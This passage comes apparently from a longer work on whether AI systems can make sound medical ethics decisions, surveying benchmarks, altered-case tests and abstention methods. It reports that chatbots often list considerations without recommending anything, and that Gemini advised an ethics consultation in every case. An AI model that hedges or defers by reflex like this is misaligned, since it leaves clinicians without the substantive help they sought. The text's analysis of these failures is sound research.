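Some of Delphi's errors depended on wording. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 percent of them, but with only 0.2 percent when the statements said that people *should* have the right. The first wording can also be read as a claim about which rights people enjoy in practice, so a change in verdict isn't always a mistake. Nautilus, a science magazine, reports that Delphi judged "becoming a robot" bad but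 "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. A cyborg is still partly human, though, so the difference between these verdicts may not be due to wording alone.

Delphi failed more plainly on a compound situation when it misjudged "performing genocide if it creates jobs", a mistake that Jiang and colleagues say humans rarely make. They note that its training data had too few trade-offs of this kind. People seldom describe genocide when they write about everyday life, and they don't need to explain that creating jobs wouldn't excuse it.

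The team tried two repairs. For the first, they collected queries that Delphi had got wrong in its public demonstration, had crowdworkers judge them, and trained an enhanced version on those judgments. The enhanced version disagreed with 0.7 percent of the statements of rights, down from 1.3 percent. Like the added cases that corrected METHAD, this repair required people who already knew the right answer.

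The second repair splits a sentence into parts and compares the verdicts on them. In "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good", Delphi rates "mass genocide" as negative and "achieve a greater good" as positive. The program adds verdicts from ten general moral rules, such as "do not kill", and marks which verdicts contradict each other. It then keeps the set of verdicts that best satisfies these constraints, which in this example gives a negative result. Jiang and colleagues compare this combination of rules and learned judgments to the philosopher John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and particular verdicts until they agree. In Rawls's method a person can revise the principles, but the program's ten rules are fixed.

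### Why more moral examples may not help

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, doubt that adding examples would be enough to correct Delphi's errors, because of how language models represent meaning. A model learns which words occur in similar contexts, so it treats two sentences as close when they are about similar things. Moral similarity often doesn't depend on shared subject matter. For example, kicking a child out of his own birthday party has little in common with not telling your mother that you smoke weed, yet the people who labelled the data classed both as subversion of authority.

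Liu and colleagues trained a small language model called BERT to sort situations under such headings and, for comparison, to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. As they increased the number of training examples from 1,000 to 210,000, accuracy on held-back reviews kept rising and approached 100 percent. Accuracy did not improve on one of the two moral datasets and improved only slightly on the other. They conclude that a model will probably classify an unseen moral situation correctly only if its training set contains one that is similar in meaning.

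Liu and colleagues argue that difficulty alone does not explain BERT's poor generalization on the moral task, because its training accuracy also approached 100 percent on part of the moral data. This argument is weak because a model can memorise its training examples however hard the task is. If the people who labelled the examples often disagreed, no amount of data would bring accuracy on held-back examples near 100 percent. Delphi's results also point the other way. Most of its data came from Social Chemistry, one of the datasets they used, and its accuracy rose steadily with more examples. Delphi had to predict whether people approve of an act, while BERT had to name the type of moral concern behind it, so poor generalization in naming the concern need not mean poor generalization in predicting approval.

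Liu and colleagues also tested two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. They trained some versions to give a verdict immediately and others to name the moral concern first. On the Social Chemistry data, naming the concern first doubled the overlap between Mistral's verdicts and the human ones, from 0.23 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the other dataset, writing out a rule of thumb first made the verdicts slightly worse. Only some intermediate steps, therefore, help a model. None of the models in these experiments was a reasoning chatbot of the kind doctors might now consult.

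### High scores on ethics tests

Large language models can do well on ordinary ethics tests. Daniel Sokol, a medical ethicist and barrister, helped design a test of honesty for doctors, with 22 realistic situations and a maximum score of 44. Six professors of medical ethics, all also doctors, determined the correct answers. Sokol (2025) reports in *Meet your new medical ethicist* that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 43. The mean was 39.8 for 139 medical students and 39.4 for 19 medico-legal advisers and paralegals. The model's one error was to overlook that a requirement was mandatory, and it corrected this when Sokol pointed it out.

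Sokol keeps the test's situations secret, so o3 is unlikely to have memorised the answers. But its training data could have included a great deal about honesty in medicine, and the model supported its answers with the British regulator's guidance. The situations, though unpublished, may therefore not be new in any morally relevant respect.

The *TRIAGE* benchmark tests language models on real-world dilemmas about which patients to treat first. *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark* reports that every model except Mistral consistently beat random guessing, and concludes that they can make sound moral decisions in medicine. Beating random guessing is a low standard for that conclusion. Triage also has published protocols, so a model could do well by recalling them.

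Suppose, with invented figures, that a model which only recalls familiar answers and a model which reasons about each case would both get 90 percent of a standard test right. Researchers could not tell from that score which kind of model they were testing. Now suppose they alter every question so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. The first model might get 10 percent right and the second 85 percent. Each altered question then helps distinguish the two, because the model that reasons is 8.5 times as likely to answer it correctly and the one that recalls is six times as likely to answer it wrongly.

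Researchers should also ask the unaltered questions, because a model that fails both versions may just lack the medical knowledge. They should also make some changes that are irrelevant to the verdict, such as giving the patient a different job. Otherwise a model could do well by reversing its usual answer whenever a familiar case looked slightly different.

### The parents who had already agreed

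Shelly Soffer, Vera Sorin, Girish Nadkarni and Eyal Klang applied this method to medical ethics in *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (2025). Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where some of them work, describes two of their alterations.

Soffer and colleagues first altered an old riddle about gender bias. In the original, a boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon refuses to operate, saying, "He's my son." Many people don't realize that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In the altered version, the surgeon was explicitly the boy's father, which left nothing to solve. Some of the commercial models they tested still answered that the surgeon must be his mother.

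They also altered a standard case in which religious parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child. In the new version, the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal. Mount Sinai gives no error rates, so its account doesn't show how common the mistake was. Poor reasoning alone could have produced many different errors, but these models gave the right answer to the well-known case, which suggests that the familiar story influenced them more than the sentence that changed it.

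The altered case is easy once someone notices the change, since no reasonable person would have staff override parents who agree with them. It therefore tests whether a model notices a decisive fact, not whether it can weigh a new consideration against an old one, as staff must in the case of the infectious woman.

### Replacing the right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report a similar experiment on clinical questions in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice test, and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers". In one question the correct answer had been "Reassurance", so the altered version offered only inferior treatments and the new option. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of the questions. Six models, instructed to reason step by step, answered both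 versions.

| Model | Correct out of 68, original | Correct out of 68, altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 58 to 63 | 33 to 42 | 18 to 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 26 |

The three models in the middle share a row because the article's text doesn't match its table on which model had which drop. The drops ranged from 8.8 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 to 38.2 for Llama. The two models designed to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops.

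Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same. But the altered version requires the model to judge that every listed treatment is unacceptable, not just pick the best option, and this can be harder even for someone who reasons well. The researchers didn't test doctors on the questions, so we don't know how far human scores would have fallen.

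Correct answers are ambiguous too, because a model that remembered "Reassurance" from the original question and couldn't find it on the list would have had good reason to choose "None of the other answers". The experiment shows that several models depended heavily on the form of the question, but it separates recall from reasoning less cleanly than the case of the consenting parents.

### How a model can miss the decisive fact

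Psychologists use the German word *Einstellung* for the habit of applying a familiar solution where it no longer works. *MedEinst* (2026) tests language models for this habit with diagnostic cases altered so that a key piece of evidence counts against the expected diagnosis. It sorts the failures of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and OpenAI's GPT-5 into three kinds, based on the models' written reasoning. In "blindness", the reasoning never mentions the evidence. In "underthinking", the reasoning mentions it, but the model gives the most likely diagnosis without checking whether the evidence rules it out. In "overthinking", which occurred in advanced models such as GPT-5, the model makes up a medical mechanism to reconcile the evidence with the wrong diagnosis.

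All three failures could occur with the infectious woman. One model might discuss her lucidity and never mention the ward. Another might note that she could infect other patients and still conclude, as usual, that staff must respect a competent refusal. A third might reach the same verdict by inventing a reason why her infection is unlikely to spread. This last failure would be the hardest to catch, because a doctor could easily mistake the invented reason for careful thought.

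*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) found that models failed systematically on four kinds of clinical inference, even when they had the relevant medical knowledge. It attributes the failures to a lack of explicit internal representations and says that making models larger will not solve the problem by itself. The failures are evidence about the models tested, but the prediction about larger models needs support from experiments on larger models, particularly since systems have changed so much since August 2025.

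A doctor named Farag twice tested language models on the case of a patient who has a cough and takes enalapril, a blood-pressure drug known for causing coughs. The obvious answer is to blame the drug, but the cough began before the first pill. HLTH (2026), a company that runs health-care conferences, reports that Farag repeated the test in March 2026 on 13 models, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It describes the results as even more discouraging than those of September 2025. A single case can show that some newer models still have the weakness, but not how often it affects them.

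Altered puzzles also become less useful as tests over time. Once a puzzle and its altered version are on the internet, later models may have been trained on both, along with an explanation of the trick. If a 2026 model answers that the surgeon is the boy's father, it may have reasoned from the text, or it may have learned the new answer as older models learned the old one. A convincing repeat of the test would therefore need new alterations.

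### Two programs and one kind of refusal

Meier compares chatbots with METHAD, which he helped create. His main example comes from a 2023 study by Rahimzadeh and colleagues, who asked ChatGPT about a woman 36 weeks pregnant and in labour. She needs a caesarean because a complication could endanger her and the baby, but she insists on a vaginal delivery.

ChatGPT wrote a paragraph on each of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles. Meier thinks it handled beneficence and justice well but repeatedly confused what the woman wanted with what her doctors advised. He considers it a more serious error that the answer implied forcing treatment on a woman for her own sake is ethically equivalent to forcing it on her to save her baby. In Meier's view, only the baby's interests could justify overriding her refusal. Some would reject even that justification, on the grounds that a competent woman may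 refuse surgery whatever the risk to the fetus. But anyone judging the case should address the difference between the two situations.

METHAD had performed worst on the same kind of patient, a competent adult who refuses a very beneficial treatment, because it had trained on too few such cases. Nobody has shown that ChatGPT's answer had the same cause, and ChatGPT's training text probably contained many discussions of Jehovah's Witnesses. One answer from an early chatbot is too little evidence for a general comparison. Meier gives no side-by-side scores for the two programs, because METHAD works with numbers and ChatGPT with prose. He warns against assuming that one model's faults will recur in its successors.

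Unlike METHAD, a chatbot can produce an argument for its verdict, but Meier points out that the argument may not reflect what produced the verdict. He also notes that many chatbots list considerations on both sides without recommending anything, partly because developers restrict their output.

*Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* (Kusterbeck, 2024) describes how the bioethicist Craig Klugman encountered this problem in an informal test of Google's Gemini. Gemini did reasonably well with simple cases, such as who should decide for an unconscious patient with no family. For cases based on real disputes, it offered only general steps, such as holding a family meeting. It recommended an ethics consultation in every case. That advice may be sensible, but it doesn't show whether the model could have weighed the reasons in the harder cases.

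In the same article, the clinical ethicist Benjamin Krohmal says that talking to patients, relatives and staff often uncovers a fact that changes the whole question, and that language models could not yet do this. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, report a related weakness in diagnosis after testing 21 language models on a series of clinical scenarios. The models often failed to work through the investigation and to list the diagnoses worth testing, although under some conditions all of them reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time. A chatbot can therefore make the right diagnosis from a complete description and still be a poor guide to what a doctor should find out next.

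### Progress on unfamiliar puzzles

Recent models do better on other tests of new problems. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in small, game-like environments without explaining the rules or the goal, which the system must discover by acting. People can solve all of the environments. At the test's release, the best score by a leading model was 0.50 percent (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, March 2026). The foundation reported scores of 30.16 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September.

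The September figure comes from the foundation's Standard harness, software that connects models to the test so that they can be compared on similar terms. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same day with OpenAI's features for managing the model's working information, so the result depends on the surrounding software as well as the model. Even so, the rise in scores within six months is hard to reconcile with the claim that these systems can only repeat answers to familiar problems. GPT-5, ChatGPT-5.2 and the models in Bedi and colleagues' experiment are older than the two that made this progress, so their failures may overstate the weakness of current systems.

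A defender of premise 5 can point out that a puzzle player can see when a move has worked. If a door opens, the player has learned something about the rules. A doctor who isolates the infectious woman gets no such feedback on whether she gave enough weight to the woman's freedom, and she can't try both options on the same patient and keep the better one.

The puzzles also have a goal that the player can discover. In the case of the woman on the ward, staff know most of what each option would lead to, but they disagree about which result is better. Skill at finding hidden rules might help a model work out how an infection could spread through a ward, or find an overlooked way to protect everyone. But when one of the people involved has to lose something, that skill does not determine who it should be.

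The puzzle scores bear on part of premise 5. Noticing an unexpected fact and working out its consequences is a large part of handling an unusual case, and the scores make it more plausible that machines can do this. They provide little evidence about how well machines do the weighing that follows. A model that fails at puzzles also isn't necessarily bad at moral questions, since a wise nurse might do poorly at puzzles too.

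### Learned answers and learned reasoning

Critics can read all these results as evidence that language models still extend patterns. On this reading, a model that recommends overriding parents who have agreed is completing a familiar story. Meier argues that chatbots may come to reflect majority opinion on many ethical issues because they predict likely words, but that moral reasons and deliberation don't cause their answers. Written reasoning would then be more text of the same kind, and GPT-5's invented mechanisms would be an example of reasoning added to an answer the model would have given anyway.

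The rival reading is that reasoning can itself be a learned pattern. A child who has seen enough worked examples of column addition can add two numbers that nobody has added before, because the pattern she learned is a series of steps. A model may similarly have learned from millions of arguments to check who else could be harmed, whether the patient understands, and whether a gentler option exists. Those checks apply to the infectious woman even if no past case resembles hers.

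The difference between the two readings lies in what the written reasoning does. If r stands for a piece of reasoning that the model might write, then

P(verdict | case) = sum over r of P(r | case) × P(verdict | case, r)

A model uses its written reasoning, r, to the extent that changing r changes the probability of its verdict. Suppose a model writes that the woman could infect her neighbour and then recommends isolating her. Researchers could change that sentence to say that the strain doesn't spread, and let the model continue. If it still recommended isolation, it would not have been relying on the danger it cited.

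Bedi and colleagues' results fit the second reading somewhat better, since the two reasoning models lost the fewest points. But those two models differed from the other four in many ways, and all six wrote out some reasoning. Both readings could also be true of the same model, which might reason through some cases and fall back on a familiar answer in others. Doctors do this too, and psychologists had a word for the habit long before chatbots existed.

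Clinicians also learned to reason from other people's examples, so if extending a learned pattern of reasoning counts against a machine, it counts against them too. Premise 1 is therefore damaging only in its narrower sense, in which the system goes straight from a resemblance between cases to a verdict. METHAD and Delphi work this way. Reasoning models sometimes appear to, but the evidence does not show that they always do, so it does not establish premise 5, the claim that they cannot do anything else.

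None of the altered cases required a model to weigh a consideration that past cases had left open. Researchers could test this even though nobody can supply the correct verdicts. They could write ten versions of the infectious woman's case in which the danger to the ward rises from a mild cold to a disease that would probably kill her neighbour. Reasonable people might start to favour isolation at different points on that scale, but someone who is weighing the danger should change their verdict at most once. The researchers could then reword all ten versions without altering the facts and check whether the verdict still changed at the same point. They would need to give clinicians the same cases for comparison, because clinicians might not be perfectly consistent either.

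## Whether a system can tell that a case lies outside its data

A hospital could let a program decide familiar cases and refer new ones to a clinician, if the program could detect which cases were new. Since C. K. Chow's work in 1957, researchers have studied programs that can decline to answer, according to *Classification with Reject Option* (2025).

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a program to decline to make a prediction, ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous if similar past cases received conflicting verdicts, or if the program's formula is too simple to fit the pattern in cases like it. The case of the confused woman with the leg wound is ambiguous on the hypothetical hospital's two scores. A case is novel if it differs too much from every past case, as a ten-year-old's would for a model fitted to adults.

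### Referring uncertain cases

The oldest method uses the probability that a program gives to each verdict. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for trading errors against referrals. Suppose a wrong verdict costs 1, a correct one costs nothing and a referral costs c. If the most probable verdict has probability p, giving that verdict has an expected cost of 1 − p. The program should therefore refer the case when

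1 − p > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c

With a referral cost of 0.2, the program refers every case in which its most probable verdict has a probability below 0.8. A hospital that sets this cost considers five referrals as bad as one wrong verdict. With only two possible verdicts, the referral cost has to be below 0.5 for the program to refer any case, because the more probable verdict always has a probability of at least 0.5. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that the program doesn't need exact probabilities. It gives the same verdict at 0.88 as at 0.96, so it only has to determine which side of the threshold a case is on.

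To apply the rule, the hypothetical hospital could turn its formula, "override when harm exceeds capacity by 3 or more", into a probability:

P(override) = 1/(1 + e^(−(harm − capacity − 3)))

| Patient | Capacity | Harm | More probable verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feverish, muddled man | 2 | 7 | override, 0.88 | program decides |
| Confused woman with a leg wound | 1 | 3 | respect, 0.73 | referral |
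| Lucid woman with a spreading infection | 9 | 6 | respect, 0.998 | program decides |

The rule refers the case of the confused woman, on which two sensible formulas disagreed. But it misses the infectious woman, because the program's confidence is higher for her than for either of the others, even though no past case involved danger to the ward. The suggestion that METHAD's users look more closely at outputs near the middle of the scale would miss her for the same reason.

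Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. Suppose a program gives its verdicts on some unfamiliar kind of patient a probability of 0.95, but only 60 percent of those verdicts are correct. The expected loss from answering is then 0.4, twice the loss from a referral, yet the program never refers these patients. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* confirms that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each verdict. The hospital could, for example, require a probability of 0.95 to override a refusal and 0.8 to respect one. Separate thresholds would help if the program were generally overconfident about one verdict, but the infectious woman's 0.998 would pass either threshold.

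Many neural networks become more confident as a case moves away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for a very common type of network, whose output consists of many flat pieces joined together. Beyond the data, the last piece continues in a straight line, so one verdict's lead over the others keeps growing. In almost any direction, the probability of that verdict gets arbitrarily close to 1 if the case is far enough away. The hospital's formula has the same flaw. If a nurse who is used to scoring harm out of 100 enters 70 for a patient with a capacity of 2, the program gives a probability of almost 1 that staff should override.

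The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to a form that accepts only scores from 0 to 10. Some networks also behave differently. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf show that a network built from similarities to past cases gives all answers nearly equal probabilities when a new case is far from every past one, so Chow's rule would refer the new case. They also trained ordinary networks to be uncertain about images of random noise. This made the networks less confident about unrelated real images too, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same. But an unfamiliar patient's form does not look like noise, because it contains ordinary answers to ordinary questions.

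### Measuring the distance from past cases

A program can also check for novelty directly. In the simplest form of out-of-distribution detection, it measures how far a case is from past ones and refers the case if the distance exceeds some limit. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much each feature usually varies and which features vary together, so a temperature two degrees above average counts for more than an age two years above average. The hospital might set the limit so that the detector flags 5 percent of ordinary patients.

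Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such detectors measure the wrong thing. Most rely on a network trained only to tell familiar categories apart, and measure distances between the internal features learned for that task. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to pick out pictures of dogs using the Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning how cats differ from dogs, so its features for the two animals overlapped.

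Researchers also tested how well any detector could do with a given network's features. They trained a classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and new images, an advantage no real detector has, but it still could not cleanly separate the hardest new images from the familiar ones. Most features were also irrelevant to the difference, and keeping only the most useful ones raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the features that best revealed one kind of new image made the detector worse at finding other kinds, so its designers would have to know in advance which kind to expect.

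Even a perfect detector would also flag patients whose novelty has no bearing on the verdict, such as the left-handed beekeeper.

### When nobody can learn to detect new cases

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when a program can learn to tell new cases from familiar ones. The program is trained only on familiar cases. In use, it receives a mixture of familiar and new cases, and has to classify the familiar ones and flag the new ones. The task is learnable if, for every mixture under consideration, some single training method gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error as the number of training cases grows.

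Learning to detect new cases from familiar ones alone is provably impossible in general if the two kinds can have the same descriptions. Suppose a medical record could belong to either a familiar or a new kind of patient, and a fraction α of the patients with that record are new. Accepting them all as familiar gives an error rate of α, and flagging them all as new gives an error rate of 1 − α, so flagging makes fewer errors only if α is above one half. The training data contain only familiar patients, so collecting more of them gives no information about α.

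Fang and colleagues found that, even when the descriptions never overlap, standard neural networks can learn the task only if the number of possible descriptions is finite. A form with twenty yes-or-no questions meets that condition, and a program with enough data could memorise every profile that occurs among familiar patients and flag all others. METHAD's 69 cases would be far too few for this. Fang and colleagues are more hopeful about images that look clearly different from the training images, but conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

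Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic, since detectors work reasonably well in practice. They show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, in which the number of training cases required may vary with the problem. This helps someone who can keep collecting data, but a hospital would not know how many cases its problem required. Even under the weaker definition, a detector cannot distinguish two patients whose records are the same.

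### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single verdict with a set of verdicts and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. If x is the new patient's description, y the correct verdict and C(x) the set, the guarantee is

P(y is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

where α is an error rate that the hospital chooses. A set with one verdict can serve as advice, and a set with both "respect" and "override" can trigger a referral.

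The usual procedure holds back some labelled cases from training. Suppose the hospital holds back 99 and chooses α = 0.1. For each case, it computes a score of 1 minus the probability the program gave to the correct verdict, so a high score means the program did badly. It then finds the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set for a new patient includes every verdict with a probability of at least 0.3. A patient with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets both verdicts and goes to a clinician, while one with 0.9 and 0.1 gets a single verdict.

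If the new patient is like the other 99, her score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even for a poor program, because its high scores produce larger sets. It requires only that the 99 cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. The first patient of a new kind breaks this assumption. She could not have been the fortieth patient in the records, because nobody like her was being admitted then.

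Exchangeability could still hold if infectious patients had always made up a small share of admissions. The guarantee would then be true on average over all patients, but we could infer little from it about any one of them. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Her predictions could be right for 95 percent of patients overall but for none of those under 25, if they were right for more than 95 percent of the rest.

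Patients would prefer a guarantee that holds for people with exactly their description. Barber and colleagues explain why no method can offer one without assumptions about the distribution. The data cannot rule out that a patient who falls between two recorded patients has a completely different outcome from both. For a numerical outcome such as blood pressure, a method with this guarantee would have to give ranges of infinite average length for almost every description, unless the same description keeps recurring. The equivalent for a moral verdict would be to answer "respect or override" for nearly everyone.

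A weaker guarantee would hold for every group that makes up at least a minimum share of patients. If new cases are 20 in 1,000, a 90 percent guarantee permits 100 errors overall, and all 20 new patients could be among them. To ensure that at most 2 of the 20 get a wrong answer, the hospital could demand at most 2 errors in the whole 1,000, or 99.8 percent coverage, but it would then have to refer a great many ordinary patients. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better than this crude solution if it has to protect every possible group of that size.

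They do find that improvement is possible if the guarantee covers only groups of similar patients, defined by some measure of distance. The hospital would then have to decide what makes two patients similar, and a measure that leaves out infection would group the infectious woman with lucid patients who endanger nobody. Even a guarantee for each exact description, which is impossible, would not protect her, because if 5 percent of the patients with her scores are infectious, the program could be wrong about all of them and still be right about the other 95 percent.

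### Learning when a clinician will do better

All the methods so far ask how reliable the program is, without considering who will handle the referral. A referral is of little use if the clinician is even less likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a program to take this into account. Each training case includes the description x, the correct answer y and the answer m that an expert gave. When only errors matter, the best rule is to defer to the expert if

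P(most probable verdict is right | x) ≤ P(expert is right | x)

In practice they add "defer" to the program's list of possible answers. Training rewards the program for predicting the correct answer, and also for choosing "defer" on cases that the expert got right, so the program can specialise. In one of their illustrations, an expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, partly because she has information that the program lacks. A simple program trained to classify both groups would do badly on each, but if it learns to leave the larger group to her, it can classify the smaller one correctly.

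This is the most promising method when a clinician can see things that the form omits, because it works without a record of what she sees. It requires only evidence from past cases that she does better than the program on certain records. Suppose that among lucid patients facing moderate harm, the program was right 97 percent of the time and clinicians 94 percent. The program will then decide all such cases itself, including the infectious woman's, even if the clinician would have been right about her and the program wrong. The training data included no patients like her, so the clinician's advantage in such cases never appeared in the averages.

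Mozannar and Sontag's experiments used images, offensive language and chest X-rays, for which researchers had reference answers to compare with the expert's. If a hospital used its ethics committee's verdicts as the reference answers, the program would learn only when clinicians agree with the committee.

### Twenty new cases in a thousand

Suppose 20 of 1,000 cases are new, and a detector catches 90 percent of the new ones while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest.

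| | New | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Clinicians would review the 67 flagged cases instead of all 1,000 and see all but two of the new ones. But only 27 percent of the flagged cases would be new, so clinicians might come to assume that a flag is a false alarm.

Whether patients benefit from referral depends, as with overrides, on how well clinicians handle the cases referred to them. Suppose the program errs on 5 percent of ordinary cases and 40 percent of new ones, as in the earlier example of a hidden error rate, while clinicians err on 10 percent of ordinary cases and 20 percent of new ones. Referral then prevents 3.6 errors among the 18 new patients but adds about 2.5 among the 49 ordinary ones, which leaves about one fewer error per 1,000 cases. If clinicians also err on 40 percent of new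 cases, referral increases the total number of errors. A hospital could still favour referral that increased the total if it prevented some errors on new cases and those errors did more serious harm.

This detector is good, and it works because the new cases look different on the form. If the 20 new patients instead differ only in being infectious, the form has no question about infection, and their recorded answers are distributed just like everyone else's, the detector flags them at the same 5 percent rate as ordinary patients. It then flags only one of the 20, along with 49 ordinary patients.

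A cleverer detector would not help. Any method that uses only the recorded description x gives each description some probability of a flag, which may be 0, 1 or anything in between. Its chance of catching a new case is

P(flag | new) = sum over x of P(x | new) × P(flag | x)

and its chance of flagging an ordinary case is

P(flag | ordinary) = sum over x of P(x | ordinary) × P(flag | x)

If the features x have the same distribution in new and ordinary cases, any rule that decides only from x flags both at the same rate. To catch 18 of the 20 infectious patients, the hospital would therefore have to flag 90 percent of all its patients. This limit applies to Chow's rule, distance measures, conformal sets and learned deferral, since each decides from x. It would apply even to a detector trained on thousands of labelled infectious patients, and it also applies to a doctor who reads only the form.

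Real records may contain indirect clues. If 30 percent of the 20 infectious patients had a recorded fever, compared with 10 percent of the others, flagging everyone with a fever would catch 6 infectious patients and miss 14, while also flagging 98 ordinary patients. Someone would first have to think of fever as a clue, or a program would have to learn it from patients already labelled as infectious.

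### Getting the missing fact into the record

A system can detect a consideration that its form leaves out only if it receives information beyond the form, such as free text. A nurse's note might mention that the infection is spreading, and a program could refer any patient whose note contains a consideration that no field covers. But this depends on the nurse mentioning it, and notes also contain many facts that are irrelevant to any decision.

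The program could also ask the clinician questions before giving a verdict. A fixed list of specific questions would cover only what the developers foresaw, but an open question, such as "What about this patient does the form leave out?", could reveal something they didn't. Open questions would also bring more false alarms. If staff mentioned the infection for 14 of the 20 patients but also reported something unusual about 100 ordinary patients, the hospital would have 114 referrals and six missed cases.

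Finally, a person could see every patient, as the doctor who noticed the neighbour having chemotherapy did. This loses much of the time the program would have saved. It also works only if the person still notices such things with the program's verdict in front of them.

### Whether language models decline to answer

A doctor who describes the infectious woman to a large language model may forget to mention the danger to the ward. A good model might detect that the description is incomplete and prompt the doctor for more information or give no verdict.

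Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested something close to this with medical multiple-choice questions, some from American licensing examinations and others from a private collection of clinical reasoning questions. They used a language model to identify and remove details needed for the correct answer, then presented both the original and altered questions with and without an option to abstain. They recorded how often models abstained and measured the models' uncertainty by the size of a conformal set with 90 percent coverage.

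Even highly accurate models often failed to abstain when they were uncertain. Adding the option to abstain generally affected their uncertainty much more than removing essential details did, though there were exceptions such as GPT-4.1, whose uncertainty did not always rise when it could abstain. This is discouraging, because a model that could detect missing information should have become much more uncertain when the details were removed. Larger models were not consistently better at abstaining, and neither worked examples nor instructions to reason step by step helped much.

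Part of the effect may be an artefact, because adding an option to a question also adds an answer that can enter the set. Removing details may also have left some questions answerable. Machcha and colleagues could not include OpenAI's reasoning models, since the company does not release the probabilities that the method requires, but they did test Qwen models with and without their reasoning mode. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which covers subjects well beyond medicine, found that reasoning models also fail on unanswerable questions.

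Hospitals can make a model safer by giving it an explicit option to refer a case. The case of the infectious woman is harder than the altered questions, though. An examination question without its key laboratory result may be visibly incomplete, but a description of a lucid patient who refuses a drip has no obvious gap, and nothing in it suggests that the patient in the next bed is in danger. To handle her case well, a model would have to produce questions about other people without being prompted, and a test that only counts abstentions does not measure whether it would.

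### Clinicians who see the machine's answer first

Machines increasingly present a conclusion before the clinician has formed one. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) reviews how this affects clinicians' reasoning. In one randomised study it describes, clinicians who saw predictions from a systematically biased model were 11.3 percentage points less accurate than their own baseline. Some also saw images of the parts of the scan the model had relied on, which were plainly irrelevant to the diagnosis, but the images recovered none of the lost accuracy. Two thirds of the participants did not know that a model could be biased in this way.

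The same study found that predictions from a standard model improved accuracy. Hanhart and Zohar also cite a trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, in which support from an algorithm raised the share of cancers detected from 73.8 to 80.5 percent without more false alarms. So seeing a machine's answer can help clinicians, but it makes them less accurate when the answer is wrong in a way they fail to notice, which is when the hospital is counting on them.

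Evidence is mixed on whether clinicians become less observant after using computer assistance. In an observational study at several centres, doctors who had become used to assistance during colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of their unassisted procedures, compared with 28.4 percent before the assistance was introduced. Other changes, such as a different mix of patients, could explain some of that fall. A prospective trial that tested doctors after the system had been withdrawn found no decline.

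An ethnographic study by Lebovitz and colleagues, which Hanhart and Zohar also discuss, suggests that whether doctors scrutinise an algorithm's output depends partly on the evidence available to them. In one of three radiology departments, doctors investigated whenever the algorithm disagreed with them. They were reading chest scans and could look at neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare earlier images. In the other two departments, doctors either accepted the output without scrutiny or ignored it. *Redefining intelligence* (van Voorst, 2025) reports a similar contrast from fieldwork in four hospitals. In one of the two cases it describes, doctors used the system to work through diagnoses interactively. In the other, the staff formally responsible for overseeing the system trusted it naively, did not understand how it worked and contributed little critical judgment.

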